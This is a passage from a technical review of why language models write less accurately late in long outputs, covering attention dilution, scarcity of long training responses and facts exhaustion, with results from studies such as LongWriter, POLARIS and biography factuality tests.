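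How soon this happens depends on the spread, δ. Veličković and colleagues measured δ in two of Google's Gemma models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens, and the averages were 5.7 and 5.8. A head with that spread could put at most 7% or 8% of its attention on any one token of the file. But the largest spread in the smaller model was 14.8, enough for a head to put up to 96% of its attention on one token among 100,000. In the larger model it was 32.7, enough for a head to put nearly all of its attention on one token among a trillion. So the theorem allows some heads to stay sharp at any length that models now write.

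### Scaling scores and ignoring tokens

The required gap grows with the logarithm of the length, so one remedy multiplies the scores by that logarithm. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, replaces each score z with s × ln(n) × z, where s is a constant that the model learns. For one relevant token with a gap g over equal competitors, this gives

ln(weight / (1 − weight)) ≈ (s × g − 1) × ln(n)

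If g is greater than 1/s, the weight now rises towards 100% as the text grows. Nakanishi let a model with 162 million parameters learn a separate multiplier for each length, and chose the logarithm after finding that these multipliers closely followed a logarithmic curve. Models trained with the logarithmic multiplier on texts of 1,024 tokens could still find a key fact reasonably well in inputs about ten times as long.

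Sparse attention instead gives many tokens a weight of exactly zero. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, use a family of functions called α-entmax. With α = 2, the weight is

weight of token i = max(0, z_i − τ)

where the threshold τ makes the weights add up to one. In the example with a gap of 8, the relevant token gets 100% of the attention at any length, because all the others fall below the threshold. A version that also adjusts the scaling for each head got 95.3% on an artificial recall task at 65,000 tokens, after training on only 64. Fixed settings can remove too many tokens when a task needs many of them.

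Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues tested both ideas on more realistic inputs in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026). They trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters to pick the document that answers a question. As the collection grew from 500 to 10,000 documents, or about a million tokens, the relevant document's share of one layer's attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01, and accuracy fell from 95.8% to 0.2%. The document's own score also fell, so the number of competing documents wasn't the only cause. Logarithmic scaling raised accuracy to about 17%, and keeping only the 256 most promising documents raised it to 18.8%, close to the 20.2% that a conventional search model of the same size achieved.

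Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *AdaRoPE* that a single scaling rule can't suit every head. They measured how many tokens a head effectively attends to, calculated as 1 divided by the sum of its squared attention weights. In Llama 3 8B, one head attended to one or two tokens at every length, while another attended to hundreds, and that number grew roughly in line with the length. The first kind of head needs protection from dilution, but the second has to spread its attention to work properly. Their method learns a separate scaling and position encoding for each head. On a long-input test at 64,000 tokens, it scored 51.9, compared with 12.8 for a method that treats all heads alike.

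### Strengthening attention to the prompt

These changes concentrate attention on the tokens that already score highest, which may not be in the prompt. Yang, Chen and colleagues raise the prefix's scores directly by adding α × ln(length / prefix length) to each one. Under the equal-scores assumption, α = 0.5 makes the prefix's share fall roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the length, so quadrupling the length halves the share instead of quartering it. With α = 1, the share approaches one half as the text grows.

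With the simplest steering method and α = 0.5, the share of outputs with the requested sentiment rose from 67.5% to 72.5% at 64 tokens and from 64.6% to 73.3% at 512. Dilution predicts the larger gain at 512 tokens, but these scores are for whole outputs, so they don't show whether the second halves improved most. The text also became less natural by one measure. Its perplexity, the effective number of words another model was choosing among at each step, rose from 24 to 36 at 512 tokens.

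Part of the benefit may be unrelated to dilution. At 256 tokens, a constant boost worked better with this method than one that grew with length (79.1% against 76.9%), though the growing boost did better with two other methods. One of those, Air-Decoding, combines predictions made with and without the control prefix. Boosting attention to the prefix raised its accuracy from 94.0% to 95.4%. Also boosting attention to the ordinary prompt, in the copy of the model that never saw the prefix, raised it to 98.1%, and this larger gain can't come from restoring attention to the prefix.

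Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, reports a similar result for conversations. A boost that grew with the logarithm of length made models follow instructions somewhat better, but no better than a constant boost of the same average size. The growing boost also made models echo the instructions in their replies. Repeating the rules, which helped in the conversations that Kutomanov describes, doesn't isolate the effect of attention share either, because it also moves the rules closer to the reply.

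### Gains on inputs and gains on outputs

The largest gains are on long inputs, where the model has to find something in text it did not write:

| Remedy | What was long | Measure | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic scaling (Gollapudi and colleagues) | Input, about a million tokens | Right document chosen | 0.2% | about 17% |
| Keeping 256 documents (Gollapudi and colleagues) | Input, about a million tokens | Right document chosen | 0.2% | 18.8% |
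| Head-by-head scaling and position encoding (Wang and colleagues) | Input, 64,000 tokens | Long-input test score | 12.8 (uniform method) | 51.9 |
| Boosting the prefix (Yang, Chen and colleagues) | Output, 512 tokens | Requested sentiment | 64.6% | 73.3% |
| Boosting the prefix (Yang, Chen and colleagues) | Output, 512 tokens | Requested topic | 70.3% | 72.2% |
| Logarithmic scaling (Park and colleagues) | Output, 20,000 to 32,000 tokens | Tokens produced per check | 2.6 | 4.0 |

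Only the study in the last row tested outputs of thousands of tokens, and it measured speed. Park and colleagues worked on speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens at a time and the main model checks them. As the output grew, the draft model's attention became less concentrated and the main model accepted fewer of its proposals. Scaling the draft model's scores helped most on the longest outputs, but it did not change the final text, because the main model still checked every token.

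Even here, the best fixed scaling gave almost the same result as scaling that grew with length (4.03 against 4.05 tokens per check). A more exact correction of the draft model's attention cut the average error in the attention share from 6.2 to 2.4 percentage points, but raised the number of tokens per check by only 2.7%. None of these experiments shows that correcting dilution improves factual accuracy or instruction following late in an output of thousands of tokens.

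### Why a smaller share may not matter

A head that needs the prompt only occasionally can give it a low average share of attention and still use it when needed. *On-Demand Attention* (2026) gave a small Qwen3 model full access to its context only at positions that an added component selected. In one retrieval example, the model used full access at 24 of 79 positions, including every token of the variable names it had to find. *Moment-KV* (2026) found that in long outputs from Llama 3.1, important tokens can lose attention during a stretch of local reasoning and regain it later. Attention also does not always fall in proportion to 1/length. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) examined four models over distances of 5 to 100 tokens and found that attention dropped exponentially and then levelled off.

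A small share of attention can also have a large effect. In Gollapudi and colleagues' largest collection, logarithmic scaling raised the relevant document's share of one layer's attention from 0.18% to only 1.9%, but the model's accuracy rose from 0.2% to about 17%.

The output may also reinforce the prompt's instructions. If a prompt asks for a story in French, every French sentence is a cue to continue in French, even if the model doesn't attend to the prompt itself. A requirement for floor 80 of a skyscraper has no such cue in the text about earlier floors. Dilution should therefore reduce compliance with isolated late requirements more than with rules the output keeps illustrating. McMillan's coding agent doesn't fit this argument well, because its earlier functions contained many examples of the required comment and its compliance still fell in two of the three tasks.

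Xiang measured the prompt's influence directly by placing two different prompts before the same human-written text, so any remaining difference in the model's internal state had to come from the prompts. In trained models, the difference shrank roughly in proportion to t^(−0.55) to t^(−0.7), where t is the distance from the prompt. At ten times the distance, 20% to 28% of the difference remained, so the influence faded more slowly than the simple 1/t rule suggests, which would leave 10%. The shared text was unrelated to the prompts, which gave the models little reason to keep using them. The influence might fade less in a response that follows its prompt.

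### What would show that dilution causes errors

Several studies find that attention to the prompt falls as quality does. *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (Marwah, Garimella and colleagues, 2026) tracked nine models with 1 to 13 billion parameters as they wrote, and combined attention to the prompt, drift in the model's internal state and uncertainty about the next token into one index. The index scored 0.95 at distinguishing degraded outputs from sound ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But uncertainty falls when a model repeats itself, so the index might work well even if attention played no part. Storing the models' numbers less precisely made their uncertainty more erratic but left attention much the same.

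He et al. tracked two Qwen2.5 models' attention to the required features of a 40-section diary. Where attention fell to almost nothing, the output stopped or became irrelevant, and where it was erratic, the model skipped sections. As with the shift of attention in the summaries that became less faithful, these correlations don't establish the cause. Low attention to the prompt may cause the failure, or the model may stop attending to the prompt because its text has already gone wrong. Attention weights can also mislead because many models put a lot of weight on the first token, whatever it is, which adds to the prompt's measured share of attention without conveying its content.

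Researchers can avoid the second problem by holding the text fixed. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) changed only the first token of a model's response and kept the text after it the same. Predictions still shifted at scattered later positions, some more than 50 tokens away, and the model attended more to the first token at those positions. Xiang raised the prompt's attention scores enough to cancel dilution, which stopped the prompt's influence from fading in models at an early stage of training. This is causal evidence that dilution weakens the prompt's influence inside a model, but it doesn't show that the weaker influence leads to errors.

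The missing experiment would change how much attention the model gives the prompt and count the resulting errors. Researchers could reduce the prompt's share of attention early in a response to what it would normally be 10,000 tokens later, without changing the text. If the model then made as many errors as it usually does late in a response, dilution alone would be enough to explain the decline. They could also restore the early share at a late position and compare the result with an equal boost to irrelevant parts of the prompt. If boosting the instructions helped as much early as late, the technique would be useful but wouldn't be evidence for dilution. Sinha and colleagues found that some large models remain almost perfectly accurate late in a long task when their history contains no errors, which is a reason to doubt that dilution is enough by itself.

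## Third explanation: training contains few long responses

A model may write worse late in a long response because its training included few responses that long. If so, quality should stay steady up to roughly the length of the responses in its training, then fall. The exposure bias and attention dilution explanations don't predict this pattern. The training-length explanation comes largely from a 2024 experiment on when models stop writing.

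### The LongWriter experiment

In *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked eight models for texts of 1,000 to 30,000 words. None could write much more than 2,000 words, although such models could read inputs of 100,000 tokens. To find out why, the team took a set of 180,000 example conversations, removed every response above a certain length, and fine-tuned one base model, GLM-4-9B, on the rest.

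| Longest response allowed | Share of examples kept | Longest output after training |
|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 72% | about 600 words |
| 1,000 words | 98% | about 900 words |
| 2,000 words | 99.9% | about 1,800 words |

The last two training sets differ by only about 3,400 responses, but those responses doubled the maximum output length. A model ends a response by writing a special end token, and it learns from its training examples when to write that token. If every example ends within 1,000 words, the model has no examples of continuing past that point.

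Bai and colleagues then had GPT-4o write 6,000 responses of 2,000 to 32,000 words by planning each one and writing it paragraph by paragraph. Adding these examples to the training data allowed GLM-4-9B and Llama 3.1 8B to write responses of 10,000 to 20,000 words.

Far fewer examples may be enough. In *Minimum Tuning to Unlock Long Output from LLMs with High Quality Data*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) kept only the 666 examples in which the response came close to the length the prompt specified. They mixed these with about 13,000 ordinary examples and used them to train Qwen2 7B, which was already a chat model. Its score for matching the requested length rose from 49 to 76 out of 100. The model probably already had most of the ability to write at length, and the training mainly changed when it stopped.

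Long examples don't always help. Bai and colleagues also tried training on 6,000 long texts from pretraining data, paired with prompts that a model wrote to fit them. The resulting model still scored zero for length on requests for more than 4,000 words. They blame the messy web text and unrealistic prompts.

### Few long responses, or unfamiliar distances

The mismatch can take two forms. In the first, fine-tuning contains too few long responses. Even datasets meant for long-context training often have short answers. *Shifting Long-Context LLMs Research from Input to Output* (Wu et al.) lists two whose inputs average about 6,000 and 12,000 words but whose responses average 218 and 169. According to *Skrull* (2025), 99.89% of the examples in Llama 3's long-context fine-tuning data average under 1,000 tokens, including the prompt.

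The way training averages errors can make the shortage worse. If training averages the error within each response and then across responses, a token in a 10,000-token response counts a hundredth as much as one in a 100-token response. Bai and colleagues found that this made long outputs worse, so they gave every token the same weight.

In the second form, the model has to relate tokens that are further apart than those it usually met in training. Most current models represent distance with rotary position embedding (RoPE). It divides the lists of numbers that attention compares into pairs, and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. For two tokens at positions i and j, the difference in angle depends only on how far apart they are:

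difference in angle for pair k = (i − j) × θ_k

Each pair has its own speed, θ_k. With a common early setting (128 numbers per attention head and a base of 10,000), the fastest pair completes a full turn about every six tokens and the slowest about every 54,000. In a model trained on texts of 4,096 tokens, the slowest pair therefore never turns more than 27 degrees. At a distance of 16,000 tokens it turns 106 degrees, an angle it never reached in training. Attention scores can then become unreliable and the text can break down. To address this, developers usually slow the rotations and train the model further on longer texts.

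Long distances between tokens are also rare within the trained range. A text of L tokens contains L − i pairs of tokens at distance i, so a 2,048-token text has 2,047 pairs of neighbours but only one pair at distance 2,047. In *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?*, An, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained two models with 1.3 billion parameters, one on texts of up to 2,048 tokens and the other on texts of up to 4,096. Both learned to find planted numbers in inputs of 1,280 tokens once that distance had occurred about 100 billion times in their training.

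An and colleagues then changed how existing models number distant tokens, replacing distances that were rare in training with common ones. Without retraining, this raised the scores of Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 72B by more than 10 points on long-input tests. This is good causal evidence that rare distances make a model worse at using distant text. But training on ever longer texts does not completely solve the problem. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) found that performance levelled off or fell once the training window was roughly 16 to 32 times the average length of the test examples.

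Unfamiliar distances are unlikely to explain most of the decline within responses. An and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B had serious trouble only at distances above about 90,000 tokens, which is far longer than most of the outputs discussed so far. RoPE also treats the prompt and the response alike. A model that answers a question about a 16,000-token document has to handle distances of up to 16,000 tokens from the first word of its answer. If those distances lowered quality, the opening sentences should be worse too.

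### Does training on longer outputs improve quality?

Bai and colleagues had GPT-4o score the quality of the texts out of 100, with instructions to ignore their length. The scores for GLM-4-9B, by the length requested, were:

| Fine-tuning data | Under 500 words | 500–2,000 | 2,000–4,000 | Over 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 85.1 | 79.6 | 71.9 | 71.9 |
| Ordinary and 6,000 long examples | 86.2 | 84.8 | 80.2 | 77.3 |

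From the shortest requests to the longest, quality fell by 13.2 points without the long examples and 8.9 with them, a reduction of about a third. However, the improvement was mainly in breadth and depth, and a model that stops after 1,800 words of a 5,000-word article is unlikely to score well on either. The result therefore doesn't show that the later sentences got better.

Que, Duan and colleagues (2024) reached a less favourable conclusion in *HelloBench*, that models trained for long output write longer but worse text. They tested models on 647 tasks based on real use and scored the responses from −300 to 100, with any score above zero counted as acceptable. The LongWriter version of GLM-4-9B averaged 3,158 words and a score of 8.3, while the ordinary chat version averaged 1,212 words and a score of 13.9.

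But the results by task type don't support the idea that length caused the lower score. The gap comes from summaries, on which LongWriter scored −35.0 and the chat version −5.4. LongWriter's summaries averaged only 439 words. On the other four task types, LongWriter averaged 19.2 and the chat version 18.7. LongWriter did better at continuing stories and writing from prompts, where its outputs were more than twice as long.

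Que and colleagues also set minimum lengths of 2,000 to 16,000 words. From the shortest minimum to the longest, GPT-4o's score fell from 7 to −137, although its responses only shrank from 1,636 words to 1,368. It's unlikely that its writing got that much worse, so the judge was probably penalising the missing words. LongWriter's score fell only from 7 to −10, while its responses grew from 3,351 words to 10,010.

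Que and colleagues compared three models with versions adapted to read longer inputs, and all three adapted versions scored lower on writing. This is further evidence that the problem isn't a lack of practice with long distances within a text.

### Reinforcement learning for long writing

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to write at length without any long examples. In *LongWriter-Zero*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025) rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for suitable length, good writing and correct format, with a limit of 14,000 tokens per response. In comparisons with other models' texts, it earned a rating of 1,221, while the same base model trained by supervised fine-tuning, partly on LongWriter's examples, earned 964. The rewards didn't cover detailed factual accuracy.

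Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026), in *POLARIS*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5-9B on 1,388 story prompts, each paired with a human-written story of at most 4,000 words. They then requested stories of up to 12,000 words. GPT-5.4 judged the stories without seeing the requested length, on a scale where serious faults can make a score negative:

| Writer | 1,000–2,000 words | 3,000–4,000 | 6,000–8,000 | 8,000–12,000 |
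|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 66.4 | 73.0 | 66.5 | 71.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.6 | 79.8 | 66.3 | 59.5 |
| POLARIS-9B | 57.7 | 58.6 | 45.7 | 44.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.9 | 31.3 | −1.2 | −11.8 |
| LongWriter-Zero | 10.4 | −33.7 | −32.9 | −41.2 |

The human stories didn't score lower as they got longer, so the judge wasn't marking down texts just for being long. The training raised Qwen3.5-9B's score by 17 points on the shortest requests and by 56 on the longest, which were for stories two to three times as long as any in the training. Training the model to write good short stories therefore helped most with long ones, which a strict version of the mismatch explanation wouldn't predict. The trained model's score did drop once requests exceeded 4,000 words, as the explanation predicts, but GPT-5.4's did too.

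GPT-5.4's results also show that stopping early and writing worse are separate problems. On the longest requests it wrote 94% of the requested length, so the old 2,000-word limit no longer applied, but its quality score was still 15 points lower than on the shortest requests.

The longest training example does not always limit output length either. When Rajendhran and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on the same stories, the model wrote about four times the requested length on the shortest requests, often more than 4,000 words, and the quality was very poor.

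LongWriter-Zero's stories averaged 11,500 words, which probably exceeds the 14,000-token limit used in its training. In a typical story, 58% of the lines were exact copies of earlier ones. Copies come after their originals, so this repetition is a fault of the later text. The model repeated itself much less on other tests, where its outputs averaged 2,500 to 3,400 words. Rajendhran and colleagues also point out that their prompts were unlike those used to train the model.

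### Reasoning models beyond their training length

Reasoning models can benefit from very long outputs if their training includes them. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) trained a model on programming problems until its responses averaged about 100,000 tokens, and accuracy kept rising with length.

The benefit tends to disappear beyond the training length. *e3* (2025) found almost no improvement in existing reasoning models when the token limit rose from 16,000 to 32,000. *Reasoning Cache* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes how models fail on problems that need more reasoning than their training allowed. Some stop too early, and others continue but become repetitive.

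One remedy is to have the model reason for a limited length, summarise its progress, discard the reasoning and continue from the summary. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way with a 16,000-token budget improved from 40% to nearly 70% on competition mathematics when it could use about 500,000 tokens in total. Each round of reasoning stays within the length seen in training, but the method also removes old mistakes from the context and keeps the prompt's share of attention high, so the improvement is consistent with all three explanations.

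Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*, come closest to isolating the effect of training length. They trained Qwen3.5-4B in several ways and tested it on 60 competition mathematics problems, allowing up to 8,000 or 64,000 tokens per answer:

| Further training | Accuracy, 8,000 tokens | Accuracy, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2% | 78.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, limit of 8,000 tokens | 50.4% | 56.5% |
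| Fine-tuning on solutions that ended naturally within 4,000 tokens | 7.8% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuning on solutions cut off at about 4,000 tokens | 18.5% | 40.4% |

Reinforcement learning with a limit on response length made the model much better at short answers and much worse when it was allowed more tokens. After training with a 4,000-token limit, the model averaged only about 5,000 tokens even when it could use 64,000. Forcing it to continue didn't improve its accuracy on these problems, so the training had affected more than the length of its responses.

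But fine-tuning on naturally short solutions did no harm. The model got worse when it was trained on solutions that the researchers had cut off and followed with a forced answer, which taught it to answer before it had finished reasoning. So short training examples alone don't make a model worse at long outputs, at least if it has already learned to reason at length. The study scored only final answers, so it doesn't show whether later steps contained more errors.

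### Why later sentences are worse

The LongWriter experiment does much more to explain why models stop early than why their later sentences are worse. Bai and colleagues changed the length of the training responses and measured the length of the outputs, but not their quality at each position.

A shortage of long training responses also can't explain why quality declines within short responses, such as biographies and summaries of under 200 words. In Bai and colleagues' data, about 50,000 responses were longer than 500 words. If other chat models were trained on similar data, their training included many responses longer than 200 words.

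This explanation is more plausible for outputs of thousands of words. LongWriter's summaries were about four times as long as ordinary Llama's, yet their last fifth was more faithful than the last fifth of Llama's. But LongWriter's training examples also differed in content and quality, so their length may not be the reason.

A better experiment would train on the same questions and vary only the length of the responses. Researchers could take a large set of simple questions with answers that a program can check, and group them into lists of 10, 100 or 1,000. They would fine-tune three copies of one base model, one on each list length, so that every copy saw the same questions equally often and every token had the same weight. Each copy would then answer 1,000 questions in one response, with software preventing it from stopping early. If mismatch causes the decline, accuracy should start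 to fall after about 10 answers in the first copy and 100 in the second, but stay steady in the third. If mismatch isn't the cause, accuracy should follow a similar pattern in all three.

A fourth copy could separate the two forms of mismatch. It would train on lists of ten, with long stretches of unrelated text between the questions and the answers, so its training would include long distances but no long responses. If it did as well as the third copy on the 1,000-question test, unfamiliar distances would be the likely cause. If it declined as early as the first copy, a lack of training on long responses would be more likely.

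## Fourth explanation: the most reliable material is used first

Min and colleagues suggested that a model's biographies tend to open with the facts that are most common in its training data. To write more, the model has to add less common facts, and more of those are wrong. Researchers call this facts exhaustion. On this view, later claims are worse because of what they are about, not because of the text's length or the mistakes already in it.

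Suppose a model can make 20 claims about a person with 98% accuracy, and further claims with 80% accuracy. A biography of those 20 claims would be 98% correct, and one with 40 more would be 86% correct. Accuracy would decline from the beginning to the end of the longer biography only if the model put the more reliable claims first. If it wrote the same 60 claims in random order, accuracy would be 86% throughout. The explanation therefore needs evidence both that reliable claims run out and that the model uses them first.

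### GPT-4o biographies of 100 to 500 words

In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for biographies of the 183 people in the test by Min and colleagues, and for descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. They changed only the requested length. A program checked each atomic fact against a Wikipedia page and, if the page didn't support it, against Google's search results.

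The factual precision of the biographies fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For the other subjects, it fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

Most of the fall in precision came early in the biographies. If a longer biography were a shorter one with text added, the second hundred words would have a precision of about 89.9% and the next three hundred about 89.4%. Precision by sentence followed a similar pattern, at 97.1% for the first sentence, 92.0% for the second and 90.8% for all sentences after the first. GPT-4o seems to have had a few very safe facts, which it used up in the opening lines, and many more fairly safe ones.

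The checking program may have exaggerated the fall by rejecting more true facts in longer biographies. True facts about obscure matters are harder to confirm with a search, and longer biographies probably contain more of them. The program disagreed with human annotators on 11% of 786 facts, which is higher than the error rate of GPT-4o's biographies. The comparison between lengths would still hold if the program erred equally often at every length.

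### Three tests of the cause

Zhao and colleagues then used the biographies to test three possible causes: earlier errors, the growing amount of preceding text, and facts exhaustion.

For earlier errors, they marked each fact in a response as 0 if it was supported and 1 if it wasn't, and calculated the autocorrelation, which measures whether errors tend to occur a given number of facts apart. If x_t is the mark of fact t and m is the average mark in that response, the autocorrelation at a distance of k facts is

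r_k = sum of (x_t − m)(x_(t+k) − m) / sum of (x_t − m)²

The correlation between errors was about 0.1 for neighbouring facts and close to zero at greater distances. With an error rate of 9.5%, a correlation of 0.1 means the chance of an error is about 19% just after another error and 9% just after a correct fact. One error roughly doubles the risk for the next fact, but the effect disappears almost immediately, so errors don't build up over the response. Even the short-range effect may be partly an artefact, because a single mistake in a sentence can make two neighbouring atomic facts false.

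The analysis compares each response only with its own average, so mixing famous and obscure people doesn't inflate the result. Mixing topics probably did inflate the runs of errors that Obaid ul Islam and colleagues reported. Two other models gave similar results, with values for neighbouring facts of about 0.10 in GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.18 in Llama 3.1 8B.

Zhao and colleagues also falsified the first sentence of each biography and had GPT-4o write the rest again. For example, they changed Harrison Ford's date of birth from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943.

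| Opening | First sentence | Second sentence | All sentences after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% | 92.0% | 90.8% |
| Falsified | 83.0% | 91.5% | 91.2% |

The false opening barely changed the precision of what followed, but little in a biography depends on the exact date of birth. A false profession would be a harder test, because the model might invent a whole career to match it.

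To test the effect of preceding text, they asked for biographies in two sections and scored only the second, which always covered the person's career in about 200 words. When the first section covered early life and grew from 100 to about 400 words, the precision of the career section went from 92.50% to 92.26%. When the first section covered personal life instead, the precision of the career section went from 92.49% to 92.79%.

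These results are evidence against attention dilution, at least in short texts. Accuracy barely changed, even though the 1/length rule implies that a 50-token prompt's share of attention at the start of the career section fell from about 25% to about 8%. But a biography repeats its subject's name throughout, so the model may be able to stay accurate with little attention to the prompt. The whole text was also under 1,000 tokens, too short to test whether accuracy falls when outputs exceed the lengths seen in training.

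To test exhaustion, Zhao and colleagues compared responses with 400 words on one topic to responses with 200 words on each of two. They pooled the results so that both conditions covered the same topics in equal amounts. Covering two topics in a response raised precision for every pair, by 2.25 to 2.86 percentage points. It rose from 86.02% to 88.27% for early life and career, and from 82.49% to 85.35% for early life and personal life. The responses were equally long, so asking for more about the same topic, rather than length, made the facts less reliable.

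The topic seems to have mattered more than the amount written about it. Career sections of 200 words had a precision of about 92.4%, and the average for career and early life together was 88.3%. If both contained equal numbers of facts, the early-life sections must have had a precision of about 84%. The gap of about eight points is roughly three times the effect of doubling the words on one topic. A response could therefore get worse because it moves to a topic the model is less accurate on, even if there was plenty left to write about the first.

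The two-topic test also doesn't show where in each section the errors fell. A model that has to write 400 words about someone's childhood might put its weakest claims last or include doubtful details from the first line.

Zhao and colleagues give examples of longer biographies with more speculative details, but one fits the explanation poorly. GPT-4o's 200-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru wrongly stated that he became chief justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court in 2009, while its 100-word biography gave the date as February 2010. The model had not run out of information about the appointment, since it gave a different date in the shorter text. The error is more like the inconsistency that Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found between short and long answers.

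### Does the model know less about its later claims?

More direct evidence on the order of facts comes from asking models about their own claims. Tu, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation*, tested models including GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, and found that factual precision was highest at the beginning of the text. They then turned each claim into a question and an answer, and asked the model that had made the claim whether the answer was right. Two measures summarise the results:

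- Self-Known is the share of supported claims that the model judges correct.
- Self-Unknown is the share of unsupported claims that the model judges incorrect.

If models use their best-known facts first, Self-Known should fall as the response goes on. ChatGPT showed signs of this. When the researchers added "none of the above" as a possible reply, ChatGPT stopped endorsing many true claims, more often those from later in the text. But in the stronger models, both measures changed little with position, even though the number of unsupported claims rose. For two Mistral models, precision barely changed either, so the number must have risen mostly because the later parts contained more claims.

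Tu and colleagues also derived a formula that links these measures to precision. Write K for Self-Known, U for Self-Unknown and P for factual precision. If a model judges exactly as many claims correct as really are correct, then

P = K × P + (1 − U) × (1 − P)

and so

P = (1 − U) / (2 − U − K)

For K = 0.8 and U = 0.4, the formula gives a precision of 75%. If precision falls below that while K and U stay the same, the model has become overconfident. At a true precision of 60%, for example, it would still judge 72% of its claims correct, and so would give little warning that its later claims were less reliable.

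Giving the models retrieved documents raised their precision overall, but it still declined late in the response. This is somewhat at odds with the idea that missing knowledge causes the decline, although retrieved documents can also run out of relevant facts.

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) measured how confident seven open models from the Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 families were in the individual facts in their responses. When asked directly, the models reported less confidence as the response went on, which supports the idea that the best-known facts come first. The researchers also measured confidence by having each model answer the same prompt several more times and checking how many of the new answers supported each fact. By that measure, confidence was lowest in the middle of the response and recovered towards the end.

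The disagreement matters because the better of the two consistency measures was also better than the models' own judgements at distinguishing true biographical facts from false ones. In the three smallest models, it scored 0.82 to 0.84, while the models' judgements scored 0.64 to 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. But this measure counts a fact as doubtful whenever the other answers omit it. Stock closing remarks, which appear in many answers, would therefore look reliable, which may explain some of the recovery at the end.

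### Running out of things to describe in a picture

Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, can also run out of recognisable objects to describe. If a model then keeps writing, it may start naming objects that aren't there. Reducing the number of recognisable objects should make these hallucinations appear earlier.

*Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* tested this in two ways with small models, including LLaVA v1.5 7B. In one test, the researchers cropped 50 images to about a third of their area. In the other, they added two sentences describing the image to the prompt and asked for other details. In both tests, hallucinated objects appeared earlier in the response, measured as a fraction of its length.

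The test with added descriptions is more convincing than the cropping test, because cropping not only removes objects but also cuts some in half, which might confuse a model from the start. In a further version of the test with descriptions, the prompt included zero, one or two sentences about the image, and the researchers added filler so that every prompt had the same number of sentences. The more the prompt had already described, the earlier the hallucinations came. A smaller supply of new things to mention can explain this result, which is hard to attribute to a longer prompt.

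The models also seem to fall back on the same invented objects, usually ones that would be plausible in the scene. When they described the same image in response to five different prompts, only about 30% of the hallucinated objects appeared in just one response.

The study attributes the errors to pressure on the model to be coherent and complete. The model avoids repeating itself and fills gaps in the description with guesses. This explanation is close to facts exhaustion, but it adds a reason why the model doesn't just stop. The researchers also built a method that identifies likely guesses in advance and makes the model less likely to write them. With LLaVA, it reduced the share of descriptions containing a hallucinated object from 52.2% to 41.6%, while the average length hardly changed. Long descriptions can therefore contain fewer errors than they usually do.

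### Semantic drift and the case for stopping early

An earlier study treated the decline as a reason to make models stop sooner. Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024), in *Know When To Stop*, wanted to measure how sharply a text divides into correct facts followed by incorrect ones, a pattern they call semantic drift. Their score tries every point at which the list of facts could be split, and keeps the highest result:

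score = largest value of ½ × (share of facts before the split that are correct + share of facts after it that are wrong)

A biography scores 1 if all its correct facts come before its errors. Across 500 biographies by Llama 2 70B, the average was 0.78. Other models, from Falcon 7B to GPT-4, scored between 0.77 and 0.79.

These scores are less dramatic than they look. Spataru and colleagues expected a text with no clear division to score about 0.5, but choosing the best split raises the score even when the order is random. Also, only 44.6% of the facts in Llama 2's biographies were correct. Suppose a biography has 47 facts, of which 21 are correct. The first fact is always correct, and the other 20 correct facts are randomly placed. Splitting the text right after the first fact gives a score of ½ × (1 + 26/46), or 0.78, so the best split scores at least that much.

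Spataru and colleagues made a fairer comparison, with the same facts in random order, and found a statistically significant division in more than 40% of the biographies. In 37% of the biographies, the best split was within the first tenth of the facts, much as GPT-4o's precision fell mainly after its opening lines.

They then tried several ways of stopping the text before it became inaccurate. The table gives averages per biography, with the numbers of correct and wrong facts calculated from the reported precision.

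| Method | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | 19.6 | 24.3 | 44.6% |
| Stop at the best split | 8.2 | 1.8 | 81.7% |
| Stop when consistency falls | 9.1 | 4.3 | 67.6% |
| Stop when the end token is among the five most likely | 8.4 | 6.1 | 58.0% |
| Keep the most consistent of five versions of each sentence | 21.4 | 18.8 | 53.3% |

Stopping at the best split removes 92% of the wrong facts but also 58% of the correct ones. It can't be done in practice, because finding the split requires knowing which facts are true. The consistency rule, which can be used in practice, compares each sentence with other biographies that the model writes of the same person and stops when agreement is much lower than it was for the first sentence. It also discards more than half of the correct facts.

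The last method, which doesn't stop early, has the model write five versions of each sentence and keeps the one that agrees best with its other biographies. This gave slightly more correct facts than the original method and about a quarter fewer wrong ones, but took roughly 40 times as much computation. The model could therefore have avoided many of the errors in the original biographies without shortening them, so it had not simply run out of true things to write.

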